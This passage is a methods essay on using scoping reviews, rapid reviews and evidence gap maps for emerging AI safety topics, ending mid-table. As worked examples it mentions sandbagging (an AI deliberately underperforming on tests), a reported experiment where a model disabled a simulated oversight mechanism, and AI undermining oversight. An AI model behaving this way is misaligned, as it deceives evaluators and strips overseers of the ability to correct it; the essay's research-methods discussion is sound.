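# Scoping reviews, rapid reviews and evidence gap maps for emerging AI safety topics

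## What scoping reviews, rapid reviews and evidence gap maps are

Scoping reviews, rapid reviews and evidence gap maps are ways of searching a literature and describing its contents by a method that others can check and repeat. They are forms of evidence synthesis, which is research that uses existing documents as its data. Researchers in health care, social policy and international development created them over roughly the last twenty years. All three are related to the systematic review, in which a team answers one narrow question through a search, selection, quality assessment and synthesis planned in advance. A scoping review finds and describes what exists on a broad topic, usually without judging its quality. A rapid review is a systematic or scoping review with some steps shortened or dropped to meet a deadline. An evidence gap map is a table, usually of interventions against outcomes,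 whose cells show which studies exist and where the search found none.

In AI safety, such a review is often needed when a funder, ministry or doctoral student has to say what is known about a topic that is only two or three years old, such as sandbagging, where an AI system deliberately performs below its ability on a test. There are a few dozen papers, laboratory reports and forum posts on the topic, and they use different words for what may be the same thing. An expert could write a decent summary from her own reading, known as a narrative review, but readers could not tell what she missed or why she included one forum post and left out another. A systematic review would solve that problem, but it needs a narrow question and studies similar enough to compare, and a topic this young may have neither.

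### The stages of a systematic review

Every method in this family makes more sense as a departure from the systematic review. Garritty, Hamel and colleagues (2024), in *Updated recommendations for the Cochrane rapid review methods guidance for rapid reviews*, give the definition that Cochrane uses. (Cochrane is the international organisation whose handbooks set much of the standard for health reviews.) It requires explicit methods for identifying, selecting, appraising, extracting and analysing data from all relevant research. Spelled out, with sandbagging as the topic, the work has eight stages:

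1. **Question.** The team settles on one narrow question. Health reviewers build it from four parts, PICO for short: population, intervention, comparator, outcome. For instance: with language models (population), does reading the model's written reasoning (intervention), compared with reading its answers alone (comparator), raise the share of sandbagging that testers catch (outcome)?
2. **Protocol.** The team writes down its plan before the search and ideally registers it in public, so that readers can later see whether the rules changed once results came in.
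3. **Search.** The team runs a published search string in several databases. It also follows the references of the papers it includes, and the later works that cite them, which reviewers call citation chasing.
4. **Screening.** Two people independently check titles and abstracts, then full texts, against the eligibility criteria, the rules that decide which documents the review includes.
5. **Extraction.** The team copies the same set of facts from every included document into a table. In scoping reviews the usual word is charting.
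6. **Critical appraisal.** The team judges how far each study's design supports its findings.
7. **Synthesis.** The team combines the findings, where possible by meta-analysis, the statistical pooling of results from several studies.
8. **Reporting.** The team publishes the answer along with the search, the counts at each step and the reasons for exclusions.

The table below shows what happens to each stage in the other kinds of review. The scoping review column follows the stage-by-stage comparison in *How-to* (Pollock, Evans and colleagues, 2024), the rapid review column follows the Cochrane recommendations, and the map column mainly follows *Guidance for producing a Campbell evidence and gap map* (White, Albers and colleagues, 2020). The narrative column describes common practice.

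| Stage | Narrative review | Scoping review | Rapid review | Evidence gap map |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question | Keep, often loosely | Keep, but make it broad | Keep, with few interventions and outcomes | Keep, but make it broad and build it into the rows and columns |
| Protocol | Drop | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Search | Drop; the author picks sources by judgement | Keep, for documents of almost any type | Shorten: as few as two databases and little beyond them | Keep |
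| Screening | Drop | Keep | Shorten: two people screen about 20% of records, then one carries on if they agreed | Keep |
| Extraction | Drop the common form | Keep, but for definitions, methods and study types more than findings | Shorten: key facts only, and a second person verifies the critical ones | Shorten to the codes that place a study in a cell |
| Critical appraisal | Leave to the author's judgement | Optional, usually dropped | Shorten: one person judges, another checks | Optional |
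| Synthesis | Keep, in free prose | Drop; describe and count instead | Keep, often without meta-analysis | Drop; show where studies lie |
| Reporting | Free form | Keep, with a checklist of its own | Keep, and add an account of the shortcuts | Interactive table with a descriptive report |

The rapid column applies to reviews of whether an intervention works. A team doing a rapid scoping review starts from the scoping column and shortens from there, so it may have no appraisal or synthesis to cut. Pollock and colleagues describe data extraction for gap maps inconsistently. Their comparison lists it as "extensive and detailed", but their text describes it as less detailed than for scoping reviews. The map column here follows their text, which fits the way people make maps.

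### Recall, precision, grey literature and the jingle-jangle fallacy

Recall is the share of all relevant documents that a search or screening finds. Precision is the share of the documents found that are relevant. Suppose that 60 documents on sandbagging meet a team's eligibility criteria. A search for the word "sandbagging" returns 400 records, 45 of them relevant. Recall is 45/60, or 75%, and precision is 45/400, or about 11%. The team then adds "underperformance" to the search and gets 800 more records. Nearly all of these are about schools and companies, but 9 are relevant. Recall rises to 54/60, or 90%, and precision falls to 54/1,200, or 4.5%. In a real review, nobody knows the total number of relevant documents, so a team can calculate its precision but has to estimate its recall.

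A competent search can have low precision. In *Scoping studies*, Arksey and O'Malley (2005) reviewed services for people who care for someone with a mental health problem. They collected 3,867 references and included 204 (5.3%). They attributed some of the irrelevant references to countries using different terms for carers, and some to their choice of breadth over depth.

Grey literature covers documents outside peer-reviewed publishing, such as preprints, laboratory reports, policy papers and forum posts. In AI, it includes system cards, the reports that developers publish about a new model's abilities and risks, which may contain the only test results for that model. The Cochrane group advises rapid reviewers to limit their search for grey literature, though Garritty and colleagues accept that for some topics it may be a more important source than the databases. AI safety is probably one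 of those topics.

The jingle-jangle fallacy, a term from psychology, is treating two things as one because they share a name (jingle), or one thing as two because it has two names (jangle). "Sandbagging" can lead to both mistakes. Some writers have used it for language models that give worse answers to users who seem less educated, and a reviewer who groups that work with deliberate failure on capability tests commits the jingle fallacy. A reviewer who treats "sandbagging" and "strategic underperformance" as separate topics commits the jangle fallacy. Missing a synonym lowers recall, while a word with two meanings lowers precision if the screeners notice and puts the wrong documents in the review's counts if they don't.

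Campbell, Sutton and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid reviews methods series*, found that some authors use "scoping review" and "mapping review" interchangeably while others use them for different approaches, partly because the terms come from different academic traditions. They propose "Big Picture Reviews" as a common name for scoping reviews, mapping reviews and gap maps. *Key concepts and reporting recommendations for mapping reviews*, a scoping review of the guidance on such reviews, argues that inconsistent concepts and reporting have held back the quality of mapping reviews. A published review's label is therefore weak evidence of how it was conducted, and the methods section is a better guide.

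### Scoping reviews

Most scoping reviewers still start from the framework that Arksey and O'Malley, social policy researchers at the University of York, drew from their carers project. It has five stages: identify the research question, identify relevant studies, select studies, chart the data, and collate, summarise and report the results. Consulting people who know the field is optional. In the York project, national organisations, local managers, practitioners and carers supplied additional references and changed how the team saw the literature. The studies mostly measured a service's success by the carer's burden, stress or knowledge, whereas the people consulted also counted benefits to the person receiving care, the family and society.

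Arksey and O'Malley acknowledged that, because they did not appraise the quality of studies, they could not weigh the evidence for any service or identify gaps where studies exist but are poor. Their scoping study took three full-time staff six months, plus an information officer for the searches, and they warned funders against treating a scoping study as a cheap alternative to a systematic review.

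Five years later, Levac, Colquhoun and O'Brien (2010), three rehabilitation researchers who had each used the framework, tightened it in *Scoping studies*. They recommended stating a purpose alongside the broad question, having two people screen independently, and having two people separately chart the first five to ten documents to see whether they read the form the same way. They made consultation essential. They also questioned the method's use for finding gaps, one of its main attractions, because a team that doesn't assess quality may draw false conclusions about where the gaps are.

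The fullest guidance on conducting scoping reviews now comes from JBI, an evidence-based health care organisation in Adelaide, formerly the Joanna Briggs Institute. Its working group wrote guidance in 2014, made small changes in 2017 and revised it in 2020, according to *Updated methodological guidance for the conduct of scoping reviews* (2020). The JBI version has nine steps, and the first three (objectives and questions, eligibility criteria, and the planned approach to searching, selection, extraction and analysis) belong in the protocol. JBI reviewers therefore set their eligibility criteria before they start reading, whereas Arksey and O'Malley (2005) devised theirs as they grew familiar with the literature.

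Reviewers of a young topic who write their criteria early may rely on terms that half the field does not use, but writing them later leaves room to choose documents that suit the reviewer. A workable compromise is to write the criteria first, change them when the literature makes it necessary, and report every change.

PRISMA-ScR, published in 2018, covers the reporting side. PRISMA stands for Preferred Reporting Items for Systematic reviews and Meta-Analyses, a checklist of what the write-up of a systematic review should contain, and PRISMA-ScR is its extension for scoping reviews. The version in JBI's *Appendix 10.2 PRISMA ScR Extension Fillable Checklist* has 22 numbered items. Two of them apply only if the team did a critical appraisal, which is probably why Pollock and colleagues speak of a 20-item checklist. The items include:

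- whether a protocol exists and where readers can find it
- the full search strategy for at least one database, in enough detail to repeat it
- the number of documents screened, assessed and included, with reasons for exclusion
- every variable that the team charted, with its definition
- who funded the review and the documents in it

The checklist suits AI safety better than its medical origin would suggest. It uses the term "sources of evidence" where other checklists use "studies", so expert opinion and policy documents can qualify, and it includes websites and social media platforms among the places to search. JBI also lists additions that reviewers can borrow from the 2020 edition of the main PRISMA statement, including the search strategies for all databases, any automation tools used in selection, and amendments to the protocol. A review can complete every item and still be poor because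 the team searched for the wrong word, but a reader who knows the field can then see the word in the reported search and object.

### Rapid reviews

Rapid reviews grew out of requests from people who had to make a decision before a systematic review could be ready. In an early description of the method, Khangura and colleagues reported in 2012 how their group in Ottawa produced short evidence summaries for health-care decision makers. Cochrane's methods group issued interim guidance in 2020, as the covid-19 pandemic began. Its 26 recommendations drew on a survey with 63 respondents, according to the abstract of *Cochrane Rapid Reviews Methods Group offers evidence-informed guidance to conduct rapid reviews*. The group could then learn from 20 interviews and an evaluation of 128 rapid reviews. Many authors had skipped steps such as peer review of the search strategy, and some had done more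 than the guidance required, for example by having two people screen everything.

The 2024 version has 24 recommendations and a time limit of six months. In a rapid review, the reviewers restrict or omit some steps of a systematic review to save time, and report which ones. Garritty and colleagues reject the idea that a rapid review is just a systematic review done faster. A team that follows every step of a systematic review and finishes in ten weeks has still done a systematic review.

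This guidance rests mostly on expert opinion. The group labels the basis for each of its 24 recommendations: 19 rest on expert opinion alone, four on evidence, and the one on eligibility criteria on a mixture of both. The group says its advice to have two people screen 20% of the records before one continues alone comes from its own experience. The guidance also concerns the effectiveness of health interventions, and the group has not adapted it to other kinds of question. It is still useful for AI governance as experienced judgement from another field, but the numbers in it are conventions.

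Campbell and colleagues published the first guidance for rapid scoping reviews and rapid gap maps in 2025. They estimate that the rapid forms take one to four months and the conventional ones take roughly one to two years.

### Evidence gap maps

Mapping reviews appeared in the literature in 2007, according to *Methodology for mapping reviews, evidence maps, and gap maps*, and several organisations then developed methods for them. The two that matter most for gap maps are the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie), which works on development programmes, and the Campbell Collaboration, which publishes systematic reviews in social policy.

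White and colleagues, who wrote the Campbell guidance, say that maps usually show "what evidence is there, not what the evidence says". The most common kind has interventions as rows and outcomes as columns. It is called an "effectiveness map", although, as they point out, it does not show effectiveness. A full cell means that people have studied the question, and they may have found that the intervention does nothing. Searching and screening follow the rules of a systematic review, and the wider scope brings in more studies, so White and colleagues expect a map to take six to twelve months.

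Organisations differ on what may enter a map, and for AI safety this matters more than anything else about the format. 3ie's *Irregular Migration Protocol Inception Report* (2025) defines the organisation's maps as collections of systematic reviews and impact evaluations that measure the effects of policies and programmes. By that rule, a map of AI governance would probably be close to empty, because few people have measured the effect of any AI policy. White and colleagues allow a map of any body of literature as long as the map's title makes the type of evidence clear. Readers may then mistake a coverage map, which shows which topics documents mention, for an evidence gap map. A policy paper that recommends incident reporting would fill a cell in a coverage map, but it would not belong in a map of studies that tested whether incident reporting reduces harm.

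### One project under several labels

"Rapid" describes a review's speed, "scoping" the kind of question, and "map" the form of the output, so one project can be all three. Say a ministry wants to know within ten weeks which methods for detecting sandbagging anyone has tried, and on which models. The question is broad and descriptive, so the project is a scoping review. The team searches only two databases and one forum, and one person screens most of the records, which makes the review rapid. The team presents the results as a grid of detection methods against types of model, with the documents in the cells, so the project is also a map. Campbell and colleagues advise authors to write "rapid scoping review" in such a case, because readers can't tell from "rapid review" alone which full method was shortened.

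The term "map" fits this scheme least well. Strictly, a gap map needs an agreed grid before coding starts, whereas scoping reviewers may develop categories as they read the documents. Pollock and colleagues illustrate the difference with a review of patient journey mapping, a method for studying how patients move through a health system. A mapping review could have met the main objective, because preset categories are enough for counting studies. But the team also wanted to know how researchers justified using the method, which required reading and analysing passages of text, so it chose a scoping review. Similarly, preset codes are enough to count how many documents mention sandbagging, but a reviewer who wants to know what writers mean by it has to extract their definitions. In a field without agreed terms, reviewers probably have to do this before anyone can draw up a sensible grid.

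### The state of the standards in 2026

Most of these standards predate 2025, and replacements for several are under way. In August 2026, the EQUATOR Network, which keeps a register of guidelines for reporting health research, still listed an update of PRISMA-ScR as in development. Its *Reporting guidelines under development for systematic reviews* also lists extensions for rapid reviews and gap maps. Developers registered the rapid review extension in 2015 and restarted it in 2024 after delays, while the gap map extension's developers had hoped to publish it by 2025. Until the rapid review extension is published, authors can use the interim guidance by Stevens, Hersi and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid review method series*.

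In June 2026, Cochrane still directed rapid reviewers to the 2024 recommendations for conducting reviews, though its methods group had reported in 2025 that it had started work on a handbook. JBI issues interim papers between revisions of its scoping review chapter. *Scoping reviews* (Peters, Godfrey and colleagues, 2020) links to three of them, which cover protocols, extraction and presentation, and common difficulties. A team starting a scoping review now should report by the 2018 checklist with the additions from PRISMA 2020, and name the version of each standard it followed.

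## Choosing a review method for a young subfield

The choice of a review method starts with what readers will do with the result. Munn, Peters and colleagues (2018), in *Systematic review or scoping review?*, wrote guidance on this because, as journal editors and peer reviewers, they had noticed authors confusing the two methods. If readers want to know whether a treatment or practice is effective, feasible or appropriate, they recommend a systematic review. If readers want an overview of concepts, characteristics or types of evidence, they recommend a scoping review, for any of six purposes that can overlap:

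- to identify the types of evidence in a field, as in a review of emergency planning that found 1,603 relevant sources
- to clarify concepts or definitions, as in a review of how researchers define bronchopulmonary dysplasia, a lung disease of premature babies
- to examine how people do research on a topic, as in a review of the ways to measure wear in one type of hip replacement
- to identify characteristics of a concept, as in a review that grouped over 1,000 findings about Indigenous primary health care under eight factors
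- to prepare for a systematic review, as in a review of people's experiences of microfinance for the UK's Department for International Development
- to identify and analyse gaps, as in a review of "occupational balance" that found no studies from outside western societies

Most of these purposes apply to young AI safety topics. According to *A scoping review of scoping reviews* (Pham, Rajić and colleagues, 2014), scoping reviews are particularly useful for topics that nobody has reviewed extensively, and they can show whether a full systematic review would be worthwhile.

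In a young field, a review team that considers only the purpose of its review can choose the wrong method. A ministry might ask whether a safeguard works, which is a question for a systematic review. But if nobody has tested the safeguard, the team could spend months on an empty review, meaning one that finds no studies to include. So the team also needs to find out what kind of literature exists before it commits to a method.

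### Four tests for a topic

The team can do a rough check with a day's reading. It collects ten documents on the topic from ten different groups, including some outside its own circle, and records each document's term for the phenomenon, its definition, and what was measured and how.

The vocabulary is stable if most of the ten documents use the same term in the same sense. Eight out of ten is a reasonable bar, though no research supports that number. If only five do, a search for the main term will probably miss a large part of the literature. The outcomes are agreed if the documents that report results measure the same thing as a sign of success. The studies are comparable if a reader could tell whether a difference between two studies' results came from the safeguard or the test set-up. A deadline counts if someone will make a decision on a known date, with or without the review.

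| Vocabulary | Outcomes | Comparable studies | No near deadline | Deadline in one to six months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unstable | Any answer | Any answer | Scoping review of terms and definitions | Rapid scoping review |
| Stable | Not agreed | Any answer | Scoping review of what people measure and how | Rapid scoping review |
| Stable | Agreed | Few or none | Evidence gap map | Rapid gap map |
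| Stable | Agreed | Several | Systematic review | Rapid review |

Vocabulary comes first because every later step, including counting the studies, depends on knowing which studies are about the topic. The deadline comes last because it only moves the choice one column to the right. Munn and colleagues likewise treat the choice of a rapid review as a matter of time and money rather than purpose. Even a rapid scoping review is hard to finish in less than a month, so a team with that little time is usually better off with an expert review, whatever its other answers. Teams that want a second opinion can try Right Review, a website that Pollock and colleagues recommend, which suggests a type of review based on answers to a series of questions.

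Sometimes none of these methods is worth the labour. The sandbagging search in the previous section returned 1,200 records. If two people each screened every title and abstract at one minute per record, they would need 40 hours in total. If a topic has only a dozen documents and specialists already know them all, the team would do better to read them and publish an annotated list with the search it ran. The same goes for a topic that already has a good review from the past few months. If the question is about values, or about systems that don't exist yet, a review can collect arguments and forecasts but can't settle the question.

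### Four questions worked through

**"What do authors mean by loss of control?"** The term has no settled definition, even within a single report. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is an assessment of general-purpose AI that governments commissioned after the 2023 AI Safety Summit. Its section on loss of control describes AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". Its glossary says there is "no clear path to regaining control". If people could stop a system only by shutting down every data centre in a country, regaining control would be extremely costly but the path would be clear, so the case would meet the first definition and arguably fail the second. The report also distinguishes active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight, from passive loss of control, in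 which people come to rely on AI too heavily.

If definitions vary this much within one document, they will vary more across a hundred documents by different authors. A suitable method is a scoping review that quotes each definition in full. It doesn't require agreed outcomes or comparable studies, because it doesn't estimate an effect.

**"Which mitigations have been proposed for frontier models?"** Readers want a list, so a scoping review fits again, and a coverage map would present it well. The vocabulary is not settled. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) uses "risk mitigation" only for measures that reduce the likelihood or severity of harm. It avoids "risk treatment", the term in a general standard for risk management, because that also covers transferring or accepting a risk. Reviewers searching for mitigations therefore have to decide whether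 to include liability insurance. The paper's division into data-level, model-level, system-level and ecosystem-level mitigations would make a sensible first set of rows for the map.

Finding out which mitigations have been proposed is a different project from finding out which ones work. Before starting, the team should check which of the two the person who commissioned the review wants.

**"Does external red teaming reduce harmful outputs after release?"** In external red teaming, people outside the company try to make a model misbehave so that the developer can fix the problems they find. The question is about effectiveness, so its purpose calls for a systematic review, but the outcomes and the comparability of studies pose problems. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of research on evaluating language models and their safety, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) found no single multidimensional safety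 protocol that testers applied consistently across the ten models they examined. Organisations differ in the attackers they assume, the number of attempts they allow and the judges they use to decide whether an output is harmful.

Results can be incomparable simply because testers allow different numbers of attempts. Suppose an attack succeeds in 2% of attempts and attempts are independent. A tester who allows one attempt will report a success rate of 2%, while a tester who allows 100 will report 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, for the same attack on the same model.

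The question also concerns harmful outputs after release, not success rates in tests. To answer it, a study would have to compare releases with and without external red teaming. Developers may send their most capable models to outside testers, so a simple comparison could make red teaming look harmful. Probably few studies deal with all of this, and perhaps none do.

The team should therefore spend a week or two looking only for comparative studies. If it finds several, it can do a systematic review, even if it can't pool the results. If it finds none, it should report the search and its result, and recommend a comparative study. It should not write a broad scoping review of red teaming instead, because readers might mistake the number of papers for an answer.

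When a regulator asks what it should know by next month, the best option is a narrative review by three or four experts who disagree with one another. A month is too short for a conventional review, and someone has to judge which facts bear on the regulator's choices, which a search string cannot do. The experts should work from existing reviews and run small searches on points of dispute. They should list what they searched and mark which statements rest on their own judgement. If the decision turns out to depend on one narrow question, the regulator can commission a rapid review of it afterwards.

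### The International AI Safety Report

Guidance on evidence synthesis tends to present other review methods as improvements on the narrative review. Munn and colleagues call traditional literature reviews subjective because they rely heavily on the author's prior knowledge, but accept that they have some use as overviews. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is a stronger example of the method because its writers have added safeguards that a lone author lacks.

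The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report, which has more than 30 writers. They used evidence published before December 2025 and limited the 2026 edition to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, dropping topics such as privacy and copyright that the previous edition covered. Outside specialists read early drafts. An advisory panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations then commented on a full draft, as did senior researchers, companies and civil society groups.

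The principles in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) include only brief rules for choosing sources. Writers may use sources without peer review if they are "high-quality", a term the principles don't define. Writers should also state where experts agree, and where and why they disagree. Under the procedures for the first report, the chair had the final say on content, and panel members who still disagreed could have their views noted in a footnote or appendix. The UK government (2025) stated that the 2025 edition followed these rules. The 2026 edition has the same arrangement of chair, writers and panel.

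The writers weigh evidence mostly in prose. For example, they describe an experiment in which a model disabled a simulated oversight mechanism after researchers told it to achieve its goal "at all costs", then add that the AI systems of the time did not consistently show such abilities in deployment. They also mark with an asterisk any reference that an AI company published, or in which more than half the authors work for one. The asterisk alerts readers to a possible conflict of interest but doesn't rate the study's quality.

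Each section also describes evidence gaps. For loss of control, these include a lack of detailed threat modelling and uncertainty about the level of capability at which mitigations should become mandatory. Specialists can identify what they think people need to know without first defining categories for it, whereas a gap map shows empty cells only in rows and columns that someone has already chosen. Experts can also explain why researchers disagree, which a search might not show even if it returned papers on both sides. Bengio and colleagues trace the dispute over loss of control to different expectations about future capabilities, the behaviour of AI systems and how people will deploy them.

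Readers can't check how the writers chose their sources. Neither the 2024 principles nor the 2026 edition's account of its process describes a search, eligibility criteria or excluded documents. The section on loss of control, for example, cites six works for the view that outcomes as extreme as human extinction are plausible and four for the view that they are implausible. Readers can't tell whether that split reflects the literature, the writers' reading or an attempt at balance. The long list of reviewers makes a serious omission less likely, but readers still have to trust the writers, a need that the other methods try to reduce. By October 2026, the evidence was also at least ten months old.

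### A review organised by problems

Ziosi and colleagues also relied on expertise, but within a stricter structure. They took the stages of risk management from existing international standards (planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation) and reviewed the literature for each. For every stage, they described what it involves, current practice, the difficulties frontier AI adds and the problems that remain open. They sorted these problems into three classes: those where experts lack a scientific or technical consensus, those where AI practice conflicts with established risk management, and those where organisations fail to carry out what everybody agrees on. They also named who is best placed to act, such as developers, regulators or standards bodies.

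Knowing whether a gap comes from missing consensus or from a failure of implementation is probably more useful to a funder than a count of papers, because the first calls for research while the second may call for enforcement. The fixed frame also lets anyone who knows the standards see that the paper left out monitoring, communication and record-keeping, which it did to keep the scope manageable.

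They call their work a "structured review", which here means that the problems are organized by stage. Their description of the method gives no databases, search terms or document counts, and they say that their list of problems is illustrative rather than exhaustive. They also warn that an area may have few open problems listed because people understand it too poorly to identify more. A reader who funded the stage with the most problems could therefore neglect the least understood area.

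### Labels that mislead

Readers can inspect the search in *EvalSafetyGap*, but the type of review is less clear. Ulurmak and Kurban call the paper a "hybrid survey" in the title, a "systematic survey" in the abstract and a "systematic narrative review" in the methods section. They explain the last label by saying that the studies' benchmarks, threat models and judges differ too much for a pooled estimate to be meaningful.

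That is a good reason not to pool the results, but a systematic review can combine findings without statistics. Munn and colleagues accept a synthesis of qualitative findings or expert opinion in place of a meta-analysis. "Narrative" here describes how the review presents its findings, not how its sources were chosen, so the label invites the jingle fallacy of assuming that things with the same name are the same. The review's question, how the literature documents eight broad streams of evidence, is closer to a scoping review's, although the review also appraises the studies.

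The counts are more informative than any of the labels. Ulurmak and Kurban found 2,734 records, removed 527 duplicates and screened the remaining 2,207. They assessed 389 studies in full and included 373, or 96%, which is surprisingly high given that they passed ambiguous records on to this last stage. The criteria may have been loose, since a study had to address only one of the eight streams. They also leave independent screening by a second reviewer to future updates, so the screening may have depended on one person's judgement. Readers can find these weaknesses because Ulurmak and Kurban reported their process. The *International AI Safety Report* gives no such counts, so readers can't check it for the same weaknesses.

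### Is "scoping" a way to avoid critical appraisal?

Critics of scoping reviews suspect that some authors choose the label to skip the hardest step, which is judging whether the included studies are sound. The result can still look like a systematic review to a busy reader. People who developed the method share this worry. Munn and colleagues list this among the abuses of scoping reviews, along with mapping a subject without an obvious need and asking a very broad question to avoid the effort of writing a specific one. In such cases, they tell authors to consider a systematic review.

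Defenders of scoping reviews argue that the questions suited to the method don't require appraisal of the included studies. Pollock and colleagues add that people wrongly think scoping reviews are easier because they usually lack appraisal and meta-analysis, and that this misconception has contributed to a view of them as inferior. Scoping teams may have to extract and analyse far more varied material. But Pollock and colleagues also list overstretched conclusions, such as policy recommendations, among the method's known problems.

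Skipping quality appraisal is defensible for some review questions but not others. If half the papers turned out to be badly designed, a review of what authors mean by "loss of control" would lose nothing, since a weak paper is still evidence of how its authors use the term. A list of proposed mitigations would also still be valid. But a claim such as "external red teaming appears promising" might not hold up, so a team that wants to make it has to appraise the studies behind it.

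Appraising sources is awkward in AI safety because the established tools come largely from health research and may not suit system cards or forum posts. Ulurmak and Kurban used a simple approach, rating their confidence in each record as high, moderate or low based on features such as peer review, detail of reporting and range of models. They used low-confidence records only for background and context, and they describe the ratings as comparative aids rather than formal grades. A scoping team could do the same by adding one column to its extraction table.

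## Setting the question and defining the terms

The wording of a review's question matters more in AI safety than in most fields, because the same words later become the search string and the eligibility criteria. One team searched for the risks of "artificial general intelligence" and another for the "systemic risks" of AI. Their reviews included 100 different documents in total, only two of which appear in both.

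### Population, concept and context

JBI advises scoping reviewers to build a question from the population, concept and context (PCC). The population is the people the documents are about, the concept is what the reviewers want to describe, and the context is the setting, such as a country, a sector or a period. In "How do nurses in rural hospitals experience burnout?", the population is nurses, the concept is burnout and the context is rural hospitals. Each part becomes an eligibility criterion, so a paper on burnout among teachers would be excluded. PICO (population, intervention, comparison, outcome) doesn't suit scoping reviews, because they usually have no intervention to compare and no outcome to measure.

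AI topics rarely have a population in this sense. In the question "How do authors describe loss of control over AI in power grids?", the population could be the AI systems, the engineers who run the grid, or the customers who would lose power. A survey of whether engineers trust automated controls qualifies if the population is engineers, but not if it is AI systems. If the protocol doesn't define the population, two careful screeners can follow it and still disagree about whether to include the survey.

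The simplest fix is to replace "population" with "system". The protocol should then state which kinds of AI system count, whether hypothetical systems are included, and which years or generations of models the review covers. People the system might harm can go under concept or context.

A review question about a hypothetical system can leave that system poorly defined. In *The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence*, McLean, Read and colleagues (2021) asked what risks come with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they defined as non-human agents with intelligence at or above the human level. No such system existed, so they assumed that someone would build one. They found that 13 of the 16 articles they reviewed didn't specify what the AGI was supposed to do. They rightly call this a weakness of the literature, because assessing a system's risks requires knowing its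 tasks and goals. But their own question also limited the system only by its level of intelligence.

A review's search can also cover more kinds of AI than its title names. In *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk and colleagues (2024) asked how academic authors describe systemic risks "in relation to AI generally or general purpose AI more specifically". The 86 documents they reviewed include one on AI in agriculture and several on finance, and 36 date from 2020 or earlier, well before ChatGPT. A regulator who treats the resulting list as the risks of general-purpose AI is therefore relying partly on research about other technology.

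### From a working definition to tested criteria

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project at Georgetown University that tracks AI research, needed a definition of AI safety research and found no authoritative one. According to ETO's *How we define AI safety tools*, the staff wanted a definition that users would find intuitive, experts would accept and different people could apply consistently. They drafted the definition with subject experts, had colleagues use it to mark articles as safety research or not, and revised it over several rounds.

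Consistency is the hardest requirement to meet, because screeners mostly see titles and abstracts. If a team defines sandbagging as deliberate underperformance, for example, a screener can't tell from an abstract whether a model underperformed deliberately. A better criterion is that the authors trained or told a model to underperform, or attribute its low score to strategy rather than lack of ability. A screener can check that without the team having to settle whether models have intentions.

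The team next lists the rival terms, most of which it can take from the ten documents it read when choosing a method. McLean and colleagues compiled such a list only from the articles their review found. Those articles referred to AGI as artificial superintelligence, strong AI, high-level machine intelligence, superintelligent AI and powerful general artificial intelligence, among other names. The search string contained only the first two of these alongside "artificial general intelligence". It also contained "technological explosion", although the usual term, which their introduction uses, is "intelligence explosion".

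McLean and colleagues found 11 of their 16 articles through databases and the other five through reference lists. The database search therefore had a recall of 69% against the final set, and probably less against all relevant articles. A second search using terms from the first batch of articles would have taken a day or two. They instead recommend that experts standardise the terms through Delphi studies, in which a panel answers repeated rounds of questionnaires. That might help reviewers in ten years, but a team starting now has to search for the words people already use.

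The team should then pilot the criteria on papers it already knows. Twenty are enough to start with: ten that clearly belong, five that clearly don't and five that could go either way. Two people decide on each paper separately and write down which criterion they used. If they agree on 15 of the 20 and four of the five disagreements concern hypothetical systems, the team should rewrite the criterion on systems and test the new version on 20 different papers, since it will remember its discussion of the old ones.

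Uuk and colleagues piloted two search strings. One matched records containing words such as "systemic" and "risk" anywhere, while the other required phrases such as "systemic risk". For each string, three reviewers judged the relevance of up to 200 of the most recent records per database. They found 64 of 478 records (13.4%) relevant with the word string and 143 of 576 (24.8%) with the phrase string, so Uuk and colleagues chose the phrase string.

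These percentages measure precision. Nearly every record that contains the phrase "systemic risk" also contains the two separate words, so the loose string should find almost everything the phrases find, and more. The phrases looked better partly because the reviewers stopped at 200 records. The team could have learned what the phrases missed by checking how many of its eight starting papers each string retrieved.

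Their published list of rejected documents shows why inclusion criteria also need a pilot. They excluded 26 documents after a closer check, 16 of them for not discussing or describing risks. Those 16 include a paper on the "failure modes" of machine learning and one called *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, but they included a paper on the danger of finding alien AI during the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. All three decisions may be right, but readers can't tell what a document had to contain to count as discussing risks.

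### Changing the criteria after the search has begun

Reviewers of a young topic usually have to change their criteria as they learn its vocabulary, and by then they have seen some of the results. Suppose a team reviewing loss of control has included 70 documents, of which 40 are about AI systems undermining human oversight and 30 are about people gradually handing over too many decisions. The team, which expected the first kind to dominate, decides that the second kind isn't really loss of control and drops those documents. The share of documents about AI undermining oversight rises from 57% to 100%. The narrower definition is defensible and many authors use it, but readers of the finished review would take the 100% as a fact about the literature.

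The counts in a scoping review are results, so they can be biased. Changing a definition can change a count more than bias usually changes an effect estimate, yet scoping reviewers sometimes assume that they run little risk of bias because they don't estimate an effect.

Some changes are safer than others. Adding a synonym can only bring in documents, and the team doesn't yet know what they contain. Narrowing a definition after charting has begun is the most dangerous change, because the team knows exactly which documents will go. For every change, the team should record:

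- the date, the old wording and the new wording
- the reason, with the document that prompted it
- how many records it had screened, and whether anyone had begun charting
- how many earlier decisions changed when it applied the new wording to them

If the change alters a main result, the review should give the result under both versions.

In a scoping review of an unsettled topic, I think the freedom to revise the criteria is worth more than the protection from bias that comes with freezing them, because readers can inspect a recorded change but can't see the documents that a wrong term kept out. Freezing the criteria and accepting those losses is sensible in a systematic review of whether a treatment works, where the terms are known and a biased answer could harm patients. It is also the better choice when a team doesn't record its changes. McLean and colleagues include a protocol heading,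 but under it they mainly report that they followed PRISMA, which covers the write-up. Neither they nor Uuk and colleagues list any changes, so readers can't tell whether there were any.

### Three reviews and three literatures

A third team, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025), started from the word "safe". *AI Safety for Everyone* reviews mainly peer-reviewed research on AI safety. They posted it in February 2025, and it later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. All three teams call their work a systematic review, although each asked a broad question that suits a scoping review.

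| | McLean and colleagues | Uuk and colleagues | Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
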